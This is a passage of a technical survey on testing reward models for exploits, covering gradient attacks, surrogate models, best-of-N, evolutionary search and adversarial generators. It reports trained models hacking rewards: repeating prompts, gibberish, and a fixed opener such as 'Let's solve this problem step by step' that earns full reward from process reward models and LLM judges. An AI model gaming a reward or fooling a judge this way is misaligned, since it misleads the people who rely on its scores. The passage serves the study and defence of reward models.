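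Truncation can miss exploits in an image's layout, so the developer should run the attack at several truncation depths. With a method like ReFL, which scores only a predicted final image, the developer should also complete the chain and score the actual output.

Another option is to skip the chain and optimize the pixels of a finished image. This shows whether the reward model itself has exploits near that image, but the generator may be unable to produce them. Optimizing the generator's starting noise keeps the search within its possible outputs, but brings back the long chain.

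Reparameterization is relevant if the reward model contains a long loop, such as a diffusion model that cleans each image before scoring. The developer could search among images that the cleaning leaves almost unchanged. This is an inference from the classifier case. The failed attack on Defense-GAN is a reason to score every result with the real cleaning step in place.

### Attacking a smooth copy

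When no part of the reward model has a usable gradient, the developer can train a differentiable copy from its scores, just as Papernot and colleagues trained a substitute from a classifier's labels. Jia, Nan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward*, did this for image generators that need only one or two denoising steps. Their method works as follows:

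1. Sample several images for each prompt, score them with the original reward model, and pick a better and a worse one.
2. Train the copy to prefer the better image, using the same kind of loss that developers use for human comparisons.
3. Train the generator along the copy's gradient.
4. Score the generator's new images with the original, retrain the copy on them, and return to step 3.

Step 4 is needed because the copy is accurate only for images like those it was trained on, and training the generator moves its images away from them. In one experiment, Jia and colleagues used ImageReward as the original and treated it as a black box. One generator's average ImageReward score rose from 0.78 to 1.00, while three methods that didn't use a reward gradient reached 0.82 to 0.84. Those methods were at a disadvantage because a score-function estimate needs randomness, and the generator's second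 step is deterministic.

Jia and colleagues also trained the generator directly on ImageReward's own gradient, and training on the copy gave better results. When a substitute works better than the real gradient, that is one sign of masking, but the copy also worked on a compressed representation of the image and was built on a different pretrained network, which may explain the difference. They tuned every method to limit overoptimization, so their results show that training on a copy can lead to higher scores on the original, but not how many exploits it would find.

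An attack on a copy typically fails in one of two ways. It can exploit the copy's own mistakes, in which case the copy's scores keep rising and the original's don't. It can also miss narrow exploits that the copy has smoothed over. Transferred attacks can therefore understate the problem. Against thermometer encoding, a transferred attack left 67% accuracy, while BPDA left 30%. A successful attack using a copy is good evidence that the original's gradient was masking exploits, but a failed one is only weak evidence that it wasn't.

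### Running the repaired attack

A repaired attack needs many steps because each one is less accurate. Athalye and colleagues ran each attack until it converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps. In a talk about the work, they said the purpose of an evaluation is to try, and fail, to show that the defence is wrong. They also recommended designing the attack after the defence is final. For a reward model, this means repeating the attack after any change to the model or its preprocessing.

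The developer should run the attack with the original gradient and with every plausible repair, then keep the highest score the original reward model gives for each prompt. Suppose one attack finds exploits on half of the prompts and another finds them on the other half. Reporting only the attack with the higher average score would suggest that half of the prompts are safe, although the two attacks together found exploits on all of them.

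## Searching for exploits without the gradient

A search that uses only scores can't be misled by a bad gradient. The developer generates outputs, scores them, and has someone judge the ones that score highest. Such a search can still fail, because the generator may almost never produce an exploit, or because the scores of ordinary outputs may not help locate one. Gradient-free methods differ mainly in how they choose the next output to score. Some draw at random, which takes little compute, while others use more compute to learn from every score.

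### Best-of-N

Best-of-N takes all its outputs from an unchanged generator. If that generator produces an exploit with probability $p$, at least one exploit appears among $N$ draws for a prompt with probability

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

For $p = 0.001$ and $N = 1{,}000$, this probability is 63%, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000 draws. By the same formula, if someone judges 1,000 draws for one prompt and finds no exploit, $p$ is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. Spreading 1,000 draws over 200 prompts gives much weaker assurance about each prompt. If a prompt leads to an exploit 10% of the time, five draws will miss it about 59% of the time.

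An exploit can also be sampled but go unnoticed, because best-of-N returns only the highest-scoring output and a good output may score slightly higher than the exploit. Keeping the top 1% of samples for inspection avoids this without extra computation.

However large the budget, best-of-N can't move far from what the generator already does. It can return an output only if that output is among the draws, so it raises the output's probability at most $N$-fold. The usual measure of the overall shift is the KL divergence between the distribution of selected outputs and the original distribution, which is at most

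$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

That is 5.9 nats (units of the natural logarithm) for $N = 1{,}000$ and only 12.8 for a million draws. Training that shifts each of 200 tokens by 0.1 nats moves the generator by 20 nats in total, and best-of-N would need at least 1.3 billion draws to move it that far.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula, which many papers treat as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound. In its counterexample, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and earns a higher reward for 1. The true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as the number of draws increases. The bound is nearly exact when each output is so improbable that the draws rarely repeat, which is typical of long texts. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment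 In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to a wider class of generators, including diffusion models.

The best score also grows slowly as more images are drawn. Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, generated 500 images for each of 200 prompts and scored them with three common reward models. For all three, the expected best score rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of draws. On that trend, doubling the gain from the first 500 draws would take 250,000 draws in total. But a rare exploit could still score far above the trend, since the curve reflects only the kinds of image that appeared in the sample.

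### What random search finds in practice

Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, used best-of-N to improve images and found that the search could overfit to the reward model guiding it. They call such a reward model a verifier and the overfitting "verifier hacking".

Their first case was a generator trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They generated images from many random noise inputs and kept the one that a classifier most confidently assigned to the requested class. As the number of candidates grew, the selected images kept improving on a standard measure of recognizability, but their distance from real photographs began to increase. They had become individually more realistic but less varied as a set. The loss of variety is a real drawback, but it is not an exploit in the sense of a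 single bad output with a high score.

In their second case, they searched over 96 images per prompt with FLUX.1-dev, a large text-to-image model. Selecting by an aesthetic predictor raised the aesthetic score from 5.79 to 6.38 but lowered CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, from 0.71 to 0.69. Selecting by CLIPScore raised CLIPScore to 0.82 but lowered the aesthetic score to 5.68. For a control score, they used a language model that the search didn't optimize against to grade the images on five qualities. The average grade rose from 84.3 to 86.0 with the aesthetic predictor and to 86.2 with CLIPScore, so the selected images were on the whole better than unselected ones.

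The clearest harm was on a benchmark that checks whether objects have the attributes the prompt asks for, where selecting by the aesthetic predictor lowered the score for correct textures from 0.63 to 0.58. The predictor doesn't take the prompt as input, so the drop has more to do with using the wrong reward for the task than with errors in its aesthetic scores. Ma and colleagues point out that their search leaves the generator unchanged, so it could have produced every selected image anyway. This makes best-of-N a fairly safe way to improve outputs but a weak test of a reward model.

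### Local search

A local search uses each score to decide where to look next. The version that Ma and colleagues call zero-order search works on the random noise from which a diffusion model starts:

1. Draw a starting noise, called the pivot.
2. Draw a few other noises at a fixed distance from the pivot.
3. Generate and score an image from each.
4. Make the best noise the new pivot, and return to step 2.

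The number of neighbours to score is the number of rounds times the number of neighbours per round, and four per round worked about as well as more. The search can miss anything beyond a local optimum. Large steps made it overfit to the classifier much as random search had, while small steps kept it close to where it started.

Ma and colleagues proposed the method because staying local reduces verifier hacking. In their text-to-image experiments, it scored slightly lower than random search with the same compute on all three reward models, for example 1.50 against 1.58 on ImageReward. Someone looking for exploits would do better to draw many outputs first, then search locally from the highest-scoring ones.

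They also compared local search with gradient search on ImageNet. The gradient version backpropagated the classifier's score through the whole denoising run to the starting noise. A gradient step took about three times as much compute as a step without backpropagation. With equal compute, gradient search improved faster at first but showed no significant advantage as compute increased.

The result is surprising if the gradient was informative, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, the best of four random directions should raise the score by only a few percent as much as an equal step along an accurate gradient. The long denoising chain may have degraded the gradient, or both searches may have been close to the best score within reach. Ma and colleagues tried only one generator, one classifier and one learning rate, so their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.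 It does show that a search can lose little by giving up the gradient.

Another kind of local search selects among partial outputs. Riise and colleagues used an image generator that builds each picture in 13 stages, from coarse to fine. Their beam search keeps a few partial images at every stage, completes each in several ways, scores the finished pictures, and carries forward the partial images that led to the best ones. With the aesthetic predictor guiding the search, random search over 390 images raised the predictor's score from 6.06 to 7.19, while beam search with the same number of images reached 7.75 with 46% fewer runs of the network. Random search would need roughly 20,000 images to match that if its score kept following a logarithmic trend. CLIPScore fell from 0.71 to 0.67 in both cases. Beam search can still miss an exploit because it discards partial images that look unpromising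 before they can lead to a high score.

### Exhaustive search over short outputs

When outputs are very short, a developer can score every possible one. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, did this with ten open reward models, nine of them from the top twenty of a public leaderboard. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer, about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens depending on the model.

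Many of the top answers were sensible, such as "love" and "wonder". But some tokens, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible", scored well both as the best thing ever and as the worst thing ever. Most of the reward models also gave higher scores to more common words, and several did so even after Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive the words were. When the models scored a fixed list of more than 7,000 things, people and concepts instead of single tokens, five ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first, and another ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first.

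These rankings also place some items too low. Human volunteers ranked "Black people" around 200th on the list, but the reward models put it around 6,600th on average. Searches for high scores would have missed this error because they discard low-scoring items. Training on such a reward model could teach a generator to avoid the subject, even though the error isn't an exploit.

Exhaustive search is the only gradient-free method that can prove a set of answers contains no exploits, provided someone can judge all the high scorers, but the set has to be tiny. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives 16 billion two-token answers, which would take 19 days to score at 10,000 per second. Three-token answers would take thousands of years at that rate. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues switched to Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which uses the reward model's gradient to propose token swaps and then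 scores the candidates. Many of the best answers it found were ungrammatical, and emojis were common. Masking could have weakened that search by making its proposals little better than random swaps.

Small edits to a long output are also few enough to enumerate. A ten-step solution has only ten versions with one step missing, so a developer can check whether a process reward model gives any of them a higher score than the complete solution. A 200-token answer has about 26 million versions with one token swapped. Scoring them all takes a lot of compute but is possible for a handful of answers.

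### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary search maintains a population of candidates. A genetic algorithm scores them, keeps the best, and produces the next generation by combining and randomly changing the survivors. An evolution strategy instead maintains a probability distribution over candidates and shifts it toward those that scored well. In both cases, the number of candidates scored is the population size times the number of generations.

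*Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Evolutionary Algorithms* (2025) applies both to image generators. The search looks for the parameters $\phi$ of a distribution $q_\phi$ that maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\psi \sim q_\phi}\big[R(f_\theta(\psi))\big],$$

where $\psi$ is the starting noise, or a transformation of it, and $f_\theta$ is the unchanged generator. This is the objective of ordinary training with $\phi$ in place of $\theta$. The search can therefore reach images that the generator would almost never produce by chance, but only if some noise leads to them.

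Text has no starting noise to vary in this way, so evolutionary methods often use a language model to combine and rewrite candidates. The rewriting can drift into nonsense. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026), an evolutionary search for loopholes in rules produced the strategies with the most severe consequences, rated 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.9 for reinforcement learning. But its strategies were also much less feasible, rated 1.9 compared with 2.8. Such nonsense may still exploit a reward model that can't recognize invented details.

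### Why reinforcement learning reaches further

The searches described so far leave the generator unchanged. Score-function reinforcement learning updates it after every batch, so that the next batch tends to contain more high-scoring outputs and more variations on them. Suppose an exploit starts with a probability of 0.1% and each update multiplies that probability by 1.2. After 35 updates, the generator produces the exploit more than half the time. In practice the start is slower, because an update can't directly reinforce an output that isn't in its batch. With 64 samples per batch, 94% of the early batches wouldn't contain the exploit.

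The advantage is greatest when an exploit can be learned in parts. Random sampling has almost no chance of producing the earlier example of five particular tokens in a row, each with a probability of 1%. But if each correct token raises the score a little, reinforcement learning can make the first one common after a few hundred draws, then the second, and so on. The draws needed for each token add up instead of multiplying, so a few thousand may be enough. If partly correct sequences don't raise the score, reinforcement learning depends on a lucky draw like any other method.

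A KL penalty can also keep an exploit out of reach. For a penalty of strength $\beta$, Beirami and colleagues give the ideal result of training as

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original generator. Take an exploit with an initial probability of one in a million that scores 2 points above everything else. With $\beta = 0.1$, its odds grow by a factor of $e^{20}$, and the trained generator produces it 99.8% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is only $e^4$, or 55, and the exploit remains rarer than one in 18,000. A test for exploits should therefore include runs with a weak penalty or none, even if the developer plans to use a strong one later.

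Reinforcement learning can also miss exploits, because a generator that has learned one tends to produce little else. A single run may therefore reveal only the easiest exploit.

Liu and colleagues dealt with this by adding a rule to close each loophole as the search found it. They built 72 simulated rule systems, such as airline ticketing and drug patents. A language model proposed strategies, and a fixed simulator scored the outcomes. The search targeted these simulations rather than a learned reward model, but the experiment is useful because it compared several gradient-free methods, giving each the same number of attempts. The table shows the percentage of known loopholes each method found.

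| Search | Historical regulations | Planted loopholes | Planted loopholes in fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 54% | 44% | 61% |
| Repeated prompting with the new rules | 43% | 46% | 51% |
| Evolutionary search | 53% | 52% | 59% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 52% | 52% |

Reinforcement learning did best on the historical regulations, which had several loopholes each. Best-of-N was at a disadvantage there because it was never given the added rules. But repeated prompting was given them and still found the fewest loopholes, so having the rules wasn't enough by itself. Where the rules contained mainly a planted loophole, reinforcement learning lost its lead, and in the fictional worlds best-of-N beat it by more than eight points. Methods that need little compute are therefore worth running even when a developer has enough for more demanding ones.

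### Training a generator to find exploits

Ordinary reinforcement learning finds exploits only as a side effect of maximizing the score, and many high-scoring outputs are good. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a language model specifically to find bad outputs that a reward model scores high. Their method, Adv-RM, needs a second reward model $R_2$ in addition to the target $R_1$. For an answer $x$ to a prompt $c$, the language model's reward is

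$$R_{\text{adv}}(c,x) = \begin{cases} R_1(c,x) - \lambda R_2(c,x) & \text{if } R_1(c,x) > T(c),\\ R_1(c,x) - C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(c)$ is the average score that the target gives to the original language model's answers. The constant $C$ gives every answer below the threshold a lower reward than any answer above it. With $\lambda$ around 10, the language model gets the most reward by finding answers that the second reward model scores very low and the target still scores above the threshold. Bukharin and colleagues then keep only answers on which the two reward models disagree unusually strongly.

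Researchers used an 8-billion-parameter language model to attack three leading reward models. An attack succeeded if the target preferred the adversarial answer to an ordinary one but a separate judge preferred the ordinary one. For comparison, they trained another language model on the target's score alone, for three times the number of steps that gave the best results.

| Target reward model | Adv-RM, judged by people | Adv-RM, judged by DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, judged by Llama 405B | Prolonged ordinary training, judged by people |
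|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

The exploits were crude. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model gave them to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model gave them to answers without punctuation. A larger size evidently did not protect a model. The exploits transferred little from one model to another, so a developer has to repeat the search for each reward model.

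The success rates describe only answers the method selected, so 79% means that most of the flagged candidates were real exploits. It doesn't mean that ordinary training would reach exploits on 79% of prompts. A score also counted as high if it was merely above the average for the original model's answers. A generator trained on the target alone would have little reason to move toward an answer just above that average, which is consistent with the much lower rates for prolonged ordinary training. Adv-RM is therefore good evidence that a reward model has errors, but weaker evidence that a particular training run will exploit them.

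In a simulated setting, where a larger reward model stood in for human judgement, the full method succeeded 93% of the time by a strict criterion. The rate fell to 73% without the final selection and to zero without the threshold. It fell to 16% when the two reward models had equal weights, probably because the language model could then get rewarded for good answers that one reward model merely scored higher than the other did.

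The method depends on the second reward model being right where the target is wrong. If both overrate the same bad answers, nothing steers the search toward them, and reward models trained on similar data are likely to share some errors. Bukharin and colleagues also found that disagreement between the reward models barely tracks the quality of ordinary answers. The correlation was $-0.05$ for the original model's answers and $-0.70$ for the adversarial ones. Training the attacking language model took about 190 GPU-hours, as much as a normal training run on a reward model of that size. The team then used the exploits to retrain reward models.

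### Is reinforcement learning safer than backpropagating the reward?

If pathwise training exploits reward models more aggressively, as it is reputed to, reinforcement learning is the safer way to train. The usual reason given is that reinforcement learning does not use the reward model's gradient. An early source is *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024), which reports that training with ReFL, a pathwise method, quickly raised the ImageReward score but led the model to produce over-detailed images with high-frequency noise. According to Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, the paper hypothesizes that pathwise training is more vulnerable because it has direct access to the gradient.

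The claim is plausible for one kind of exploit. If a faint pattern across thousands of pixels raises the score, the gradient contains the whole pattern at once. Reinforcement learning has to discover it from random differences between images, which hardly ever line up with it. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) supports this indirectly. It traces reward hacking in pathwise training to gradients that aren't robust, and reduces it by computing them after small perturbations of the images and of the generator's parameters. If that helps, some of the exploits must depend on fine details that a small perturbation destroys.

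Reinforcement learning can, however, use scores alone to learn exploits that involve composition, colour or missing objects, because a generator already varies these from one sample to the next.

Hong and colleagues show how readily this happens. They trained Janus-Pro, a generator that builds images from tokens, with reinforcement learning for about 3,000 steps, using four rewards: HPS, which models human preference; an object detector; a fine-tuned model that judges whether image and prompt match; and HPS combined with the detector. Each reward mostly improved its own kind of score at the expense of others. HPS led to oversaturated colours, while the detector and the matching model led to simple scenes centred on a single object. Under every reward, the images contained structural errors such as duplicated limbs, distorted tennis rackets, and a human body with a bear's head.

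To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each pair made from the same prompt, one image with such errors and one without, and checked which image each reward model scored higher. HPS scored the correct image higher in 53% of pairs, hardly better than chance. An aesthetic predictor did so in 42%, and ImageReward, the best of the eight existing rewards, did so in 68%. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. These reward models can't distinguish many broken images from correct ones, and changing the gradient estimator won't fix that.

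It is less clear from the study how much damage the training did. On a separate benchmark, a language model rated the realism of the images from 0 to 1. The smaller Janus-Pro started at 0.36 and improved under all four rewards, to between 0.41 and 0.48. Many of its structural errors may therefore have been there before training. The larger version gives better evidence of exploitation, because training on HPS lowered its realism from 0.55 to 0.47 and slightly reduced its consistency with the prompt.

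Hong and colleagues' results show that reinforcement learning isn't safe, but they ran no pathwise training for comparison, so we can't tell whether reinforcement learning is safer. A fair comparison would also have to account for speed. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), which introduced DRaFT, argues that reinforcement learning wastes information when the reward is differentiable and therefore optimizes inefficiently. A slower method will show less exploitation after the same number of steps simply because it has optimized less. A more informative test would compare the control scores of generators that have reached the same reward, and would let both runs continue until the reward stops rising.

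Even if reinforcement learning proved safer in such a comparison, the reward model would have the same errors under both methods. Reinforcement learning can also prove less safe, as in Tiwari and colleagues' experiments, where GRPO exploited a process reward model that had resisted their gradient attack.

### Do evolution strategies exploit less?

A similar claim says that evolution strategies are safer than reinforcement learning. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied one directly to the parameters of language models. Each round creates 30 copies of the model, adds random noise $\varepsilon_n$ to the parameters of each, and scores the answers. It then updates the model by

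$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{30}\sum_{n=1}^{30} Z_n\,\varepsilon_n,$$

where $Z_n$ is the score of copy $n$ after subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The copies always pick their most likely token, so all the variation comes from the parameters.

Qiu and colleagues compared the evolution strategy with GRPO on a task that rewarded short answers. The reward was the negative difference in length between the answer and the shortest correct one, so it didn't depend on what the answer said. GRPO with a weak KL penalty or none sometimes learned to produce a few meaningless symbols. A stronger penalty prevented this. The evolution strategy had no penalty and never produced such answers, even though its average reward was higher, at 0.89 to 0.92, compared with 0.87 for the GRPO settings that did. It also stayed closer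 to the original model, with a KL divergence of 0.27 to 0.81, compared with 0.86 to 1.59 for GRPO.

They suggest that an evolution strategy rewards a whole neighbourhood of parameters, and that a model that has learned an exploit may have few neighbours that score well. GRPO adds randomness at every token and may by chance produce a single symbol that increases the reward. They say direct evidence for their account is still missing. The comparison is also small, with two settings of the evolution strategy and four runs of each.

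This experiment makes it unusually easy to separate the effect of the optimizer from that of the reward. By construction, any string of the right length earns the highest possible reward, whatever it says. Exploits were therefore available in every run, so the evolution strategy's failure to find them is due to the optimizer and isn't evidence that the reward is safe from exploitation. The reward scores don't reveal the problem either, since the evolution strategy scored as high as the runs that produced nonsense.

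Evolution strategies tend to favour broad regions of parameters, which may make them attractive for training a generator. This is a drawback for testing a reward model, because the search is likely to miss exploits that need precise parameters. To check for such exploits, it helps to also run GRPO without a KL penalty, which will probably find some that the evolution strategy missed.

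## A process reward model that resisted a gradient attack and failed under reinforcement learning

Tiwari and colleagues report the closest published case of a reward model surviving a gradient attack and then failing under reinforcement learning. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an open process reward model for mathematical solutions. Their gradient attack lowered its average score, but reinforcement learning with GRPO raised the score to its maximum with a sentence that solves nothing. This looks like gradient masking, although the two searches could not produce the same texts, and that difference could explain both results even without masking.

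### The gradient attack

Tiwari and colleagues started with eight flawed solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American competition for school students. They looked for one sequence of tokens that would raise the average score when they inserted it into all eight. The attack maximizes

$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} R(q_j,\ \tau_j \oplus e) - \lambda\,\Omega(e),$$

where $q_j$ is a problem, $\tau_j$ is its flawed solution, $e$ is the inserted sequence and $\oplus$ stands for insertion. The penalty $\Omega(e)$ is the entropy of the token probabilities, which falls to zero when every position holds a single real token.

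For each position, the attack keeps a probability for every token in the vocabulary. At each step it draws a blend of tokens with Gumbel-Softmax at a temperature of 1, backpropagates the score to the probabilities, and adjusts them with Adam. Over 1,000 steps, $\lambda$ rises from 0.0001 to 0.1.

Tiwari and colleagues ran the same attack on two Skywork process reward models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The Skywork models estimate how likely a solution is to succeed, so the score of the last step is used for the whole solution. Qwen's model identifies the first error, so the lowest step score is used instead. The researchers put the attack tokens after the solution for Skywork, but between the problem and the solution for Qwen, because tokens placed after the wrong step could not have raised that step's score. The table shows the average scores, and its last column covers eight solutions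 to 2025 problems that were not used in the attack.

| Inserted tokens | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 7B, 2025 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.237 | 0.287 | 0.658 | 0.287 |
| 1 | 0.289 | 0.222 | 0.355 | 0.309 |
| 50 | 0.576 | 0.352 | 0.354 | 0.282 |
| 100 | 0.954 | 0.346 | 0.437 | 0.245 |

The small Skywork model failed badly. The 100 tokens found by attacking it, mostly formatting and connectors like "Therefore", also raised its average score on the 2025 problems from 0.305 to 0.924. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that Qwen's model "resists optimization entirely". They attribute this to scoring a solution by its lowest-scoring step, because raising one step's score seems to lower the scores of others.

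That explanation could account for a score that doesn't rise, but not for one that falls by 0.3 when a single token is inserted, because a search over single tokens should be able to pick a line break or something equally harmless. The 7-billion-parameter Skywork model's score also barely changed, even though that model doesn't take a minimum.

The comparison with the first row is also misleading, because inserting tokens can lower a score before any optimization starts. The untouched solutions scored 0.237 on the small Skywork model. With 100 tokens inserted, the attack started at 0.11 and climbed to 0.95. Tiwari and colleagues don't report a starting value for Qwen's model, so its drop from 0.658 to 0.437 combines the loss from the insertion with any gain from the optimization, and these figures are not enough to separate the two.

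Eight solutions is also a very small sample. Their scores added up to 5.3 (an average of 0.658) without the attack and 2.8 with one inserted token. If most scores were close to 0 or 1, two or three solutions changing from accepted to rejected would explain the whole drop. The average also implies that at least three of the eight flawed solutions scored above 0.5 without any attack, so the model was already overrating some wrong solutions, even though it resisted attempts to raise its scores further.

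### Reinforcement learning against the same model

Tiwari and colleagues then used GRPO to train a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on the 2024 problems, with the process reward model's score as the only reward. With Qwen's reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to 0%. Every output had become the same sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

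Accuracy is a weak control score here, because such a small model solves almost no AIME problems anyway. In the run against the small Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%, or roughly one problem in 30. But the sentence is clearly an exploit, because it scores 1.0 without containing an answer.

Tiwari and colleagues explain the collapse by what the model is trained to notice. It penalizes wrong steps and doesn't check for progress, so the safest output makes no mathematical claim at all. The minimum over steps makes this worse. A process reward model scores step $i$ from the problem and the steps up to $i$, so deleting later steps leaves the earlier scores $r_1, \dots, r_m$ unchanged. The score of a solution cut off after step $m$ is

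$$M_m = \min(r_1,\dots,r_m), \qquad\text{so}\qquad M_1 \ge M_2 \ge \dots \ge M_n.$$

Because a solution's score is the minimum of its step scores, cutting steps off the end can never lower it. If a solution's five steps score 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.04 and 0.03, the whole solution scores 0.03, the first three steps alone score 0.90, and the first step alone scores 0.98. Taking the minimum may have obstructed the gradient attack, but it also gives higher scores to solutions that leave out their lowest-scoring steps.

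Other groups have seen nearly the same exploit. In *Stop Summation*, language models trained on a close approximation to the minimum eventually wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. This began around training step 270 in one run, and it happened in every experiment that used only the process reward model's scores. The paper attributes it to the left-to-right scoring, which gives a harmless first step a high score without information about whether more steps will follow.

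This kind of failure doesn't require a minimum, though. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which a language model judge compared each answer with the correct one and replied yes or no. The model being trained collapsed to writing openers such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." On one set of questions, the judge accepted that sentence as a correct answer 70.5% of the time. So a tester who tried a short list of known openers on Qwen's process reward model would probably have found the exploit without computing a gradient or training a model.

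One run is enough to prove that an exploit exists, but a single run that found none would have been weak evidence that none exists, because results can vary with the random seed. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, trained a small language model with GRPO against another judge, using ten random seeds on each of two sets of mathematics problems. Five of the ten runs on one set and three of the ten on the other produced at least 200 wrong answers that the judge accepted. Across all 20 runs, 88% of the wrongly accepted answers were empty.

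### Unequal feasible sets

GRPO found an exploit that the gradient attack missed, even though GRPO had less information. This would be evidence of gradient masking only if the gradient attack could also have produced the exploit, and it could not. The gradient attack could add up to 100 tokens to each flawed solution but could not remove the wrong step, so it had to make the reward model give a high score despite the error. GRPO could replace the whole text, and the text it found contained no error.

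If $A$ is the set of texts that the gradient attack could produce and $B$ is the larger set open to the language model, then

$$\max_{x\in A} R(x) \le \max_{x\in B} R(x)$$

for any reward model, whether or not its gradient is informative. The opening sentence is in $B$ but not in $A$. Its score of 1.0 reveals nothing about the highest score in $A$.

The difference between the sets can be large enough to account for results like these. Li and colleagues measured it on language model judges, using short strings found without the reward gradient. When each string was the entire response, Qwen2.5-7B accepted at least one for 95% of the questions, averaged over four datasets. When strings of the same kind were appended to a wrong answer, it accepted at least one of the resulting responses for only 3.5% of the questions. For the larger Qwen3-30B, the rates were 100% and 23%. The second test used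 fewer questions and, for some judges, fewer strings, but that can hardly explain a gap this large. These judges give a single verdict and don't score steps, so the rates may not carry over to process reward models. The results still show that keeping the wrong answer in place can make a test miss most of a judge's weaknesses, even when no gradient is used.

Additions can also work if they are long enough. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes language models that learned to append unrelated, already solved problems to their solutions and reached a reward of 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps. That reward model, unlike Qwen's, writes out its assessment. Other exploits require replacing the whole text. In *PAPO* (2026), a model trained only on a judge's ratings of its reasoning answered hard problems with a memorized solution to an easy one, and its accuracy on a set of olympiad problems fell to 2.4%. An attack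 that can only insert 100 tokens before a solution would probably have missed both exploits.

The same confusion affects comparisons outside mathematics. Bukharin and colleagues report that their trained attacker far outperformed TextFooler, even though TextFooler had 50 attempts per prompt and the attacker had four. The attacker writes complete answers, while TextFooler swaps words for synonyms, so part of the attacker's advantage may come from the freedom to write anything.

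### Three readings of the failed attack

The gradient attack on Qwen's model may have failed because the gradient was masked, because no 100-token insertion can exploit the model, or because the optimizer was too weak. More than one of these may be true.

A masked gradient is plausible on general grounds. Process reward models often produce two logits for each step, one for "correct" and one for "incorrect", and convert them into a probability with a softmax. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) describes this design for its own model. The softmax saturates like a sigmoid. A wrong step with a score of 0.001 contributes a gradient 250 times smaller than a step with a score of 0.5, so the wrong steps with the lowest scores would have little influence on the attack. Saturation masked the gradients of the two-output ballot classifiers that Mahmood and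 colleagues studied.

Some of the usual warning signs appear in Tiwari and colleagues' results, but they are weak evidence for masking:

- *A gradient-free search beat the gradient attack.* This is the most striking sign, but the two searches had different feasible sets, so it gives almost no support.
- *A larger feasible set did not raise the score.* Going from 1 to 50 tokens left the score at about 0.35, and 100 tokens raised it only to 0.437. A masked gradient could cause this. So could a lack of exploits among the insertions, or an optimizer that struggles with 50 positions at once. Longer insertions may also do more damage.
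- *Random search beat the gradient.* This sign is absent. Tiwari and colleagues perturbed optimized and random token sequences and measured the volume under the reward surface around each. For Qwen's model, the volumes were 1.57 and 0.42 with 100 tokens, and 1.39 and 0.96 with 50. The optimized tokens did much better than random ones, so the gradient can't have been completely uninformative. With one token, both volumes were 1.42, so the gradient either didn't help or had nothing to improve.

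They did not report a one-step attack or an unconstrained one, so those two signs are untested.

Another of their tests is consistent with the insertions containing no exploit. They changed thousands of problem and solution pairs and rescored them. Removing the problem lowered the Qwen model's score by only 0.07 on average, but changing the numbers in the problem lowered it by 0.85. Text before a solution can evidently lower the score by contradicting the solution. It may be much less able to raise the score, but this test couldn't show that because most of the scores must already have been high.

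There are also good reasons to suspect the optimizer. Tiwari and colleagues list one random seed and one learning rate, and the same tokens had to work for all eight solutions. The attack belongs to a family that goes back to *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021). *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (2018) found that greedy search succeeded more often against text classifiers than a related attack based on Gumbel noise, though the Gumbel attack needed fewer evaluations. The attack's success against the small Skywork model rules out a general bug, but the optimizer could still fail on a harder target.

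The restriction to insertions seems the most likely main cause, because it explains why one search failed and the other succeeded even if nothing was wrong with the gradient. But Tiwari and colleagues' results don't rule out an insertion that exploits the model, because the attack tried few of the enormous number of texts that a hundred freely chosen tokens allow.

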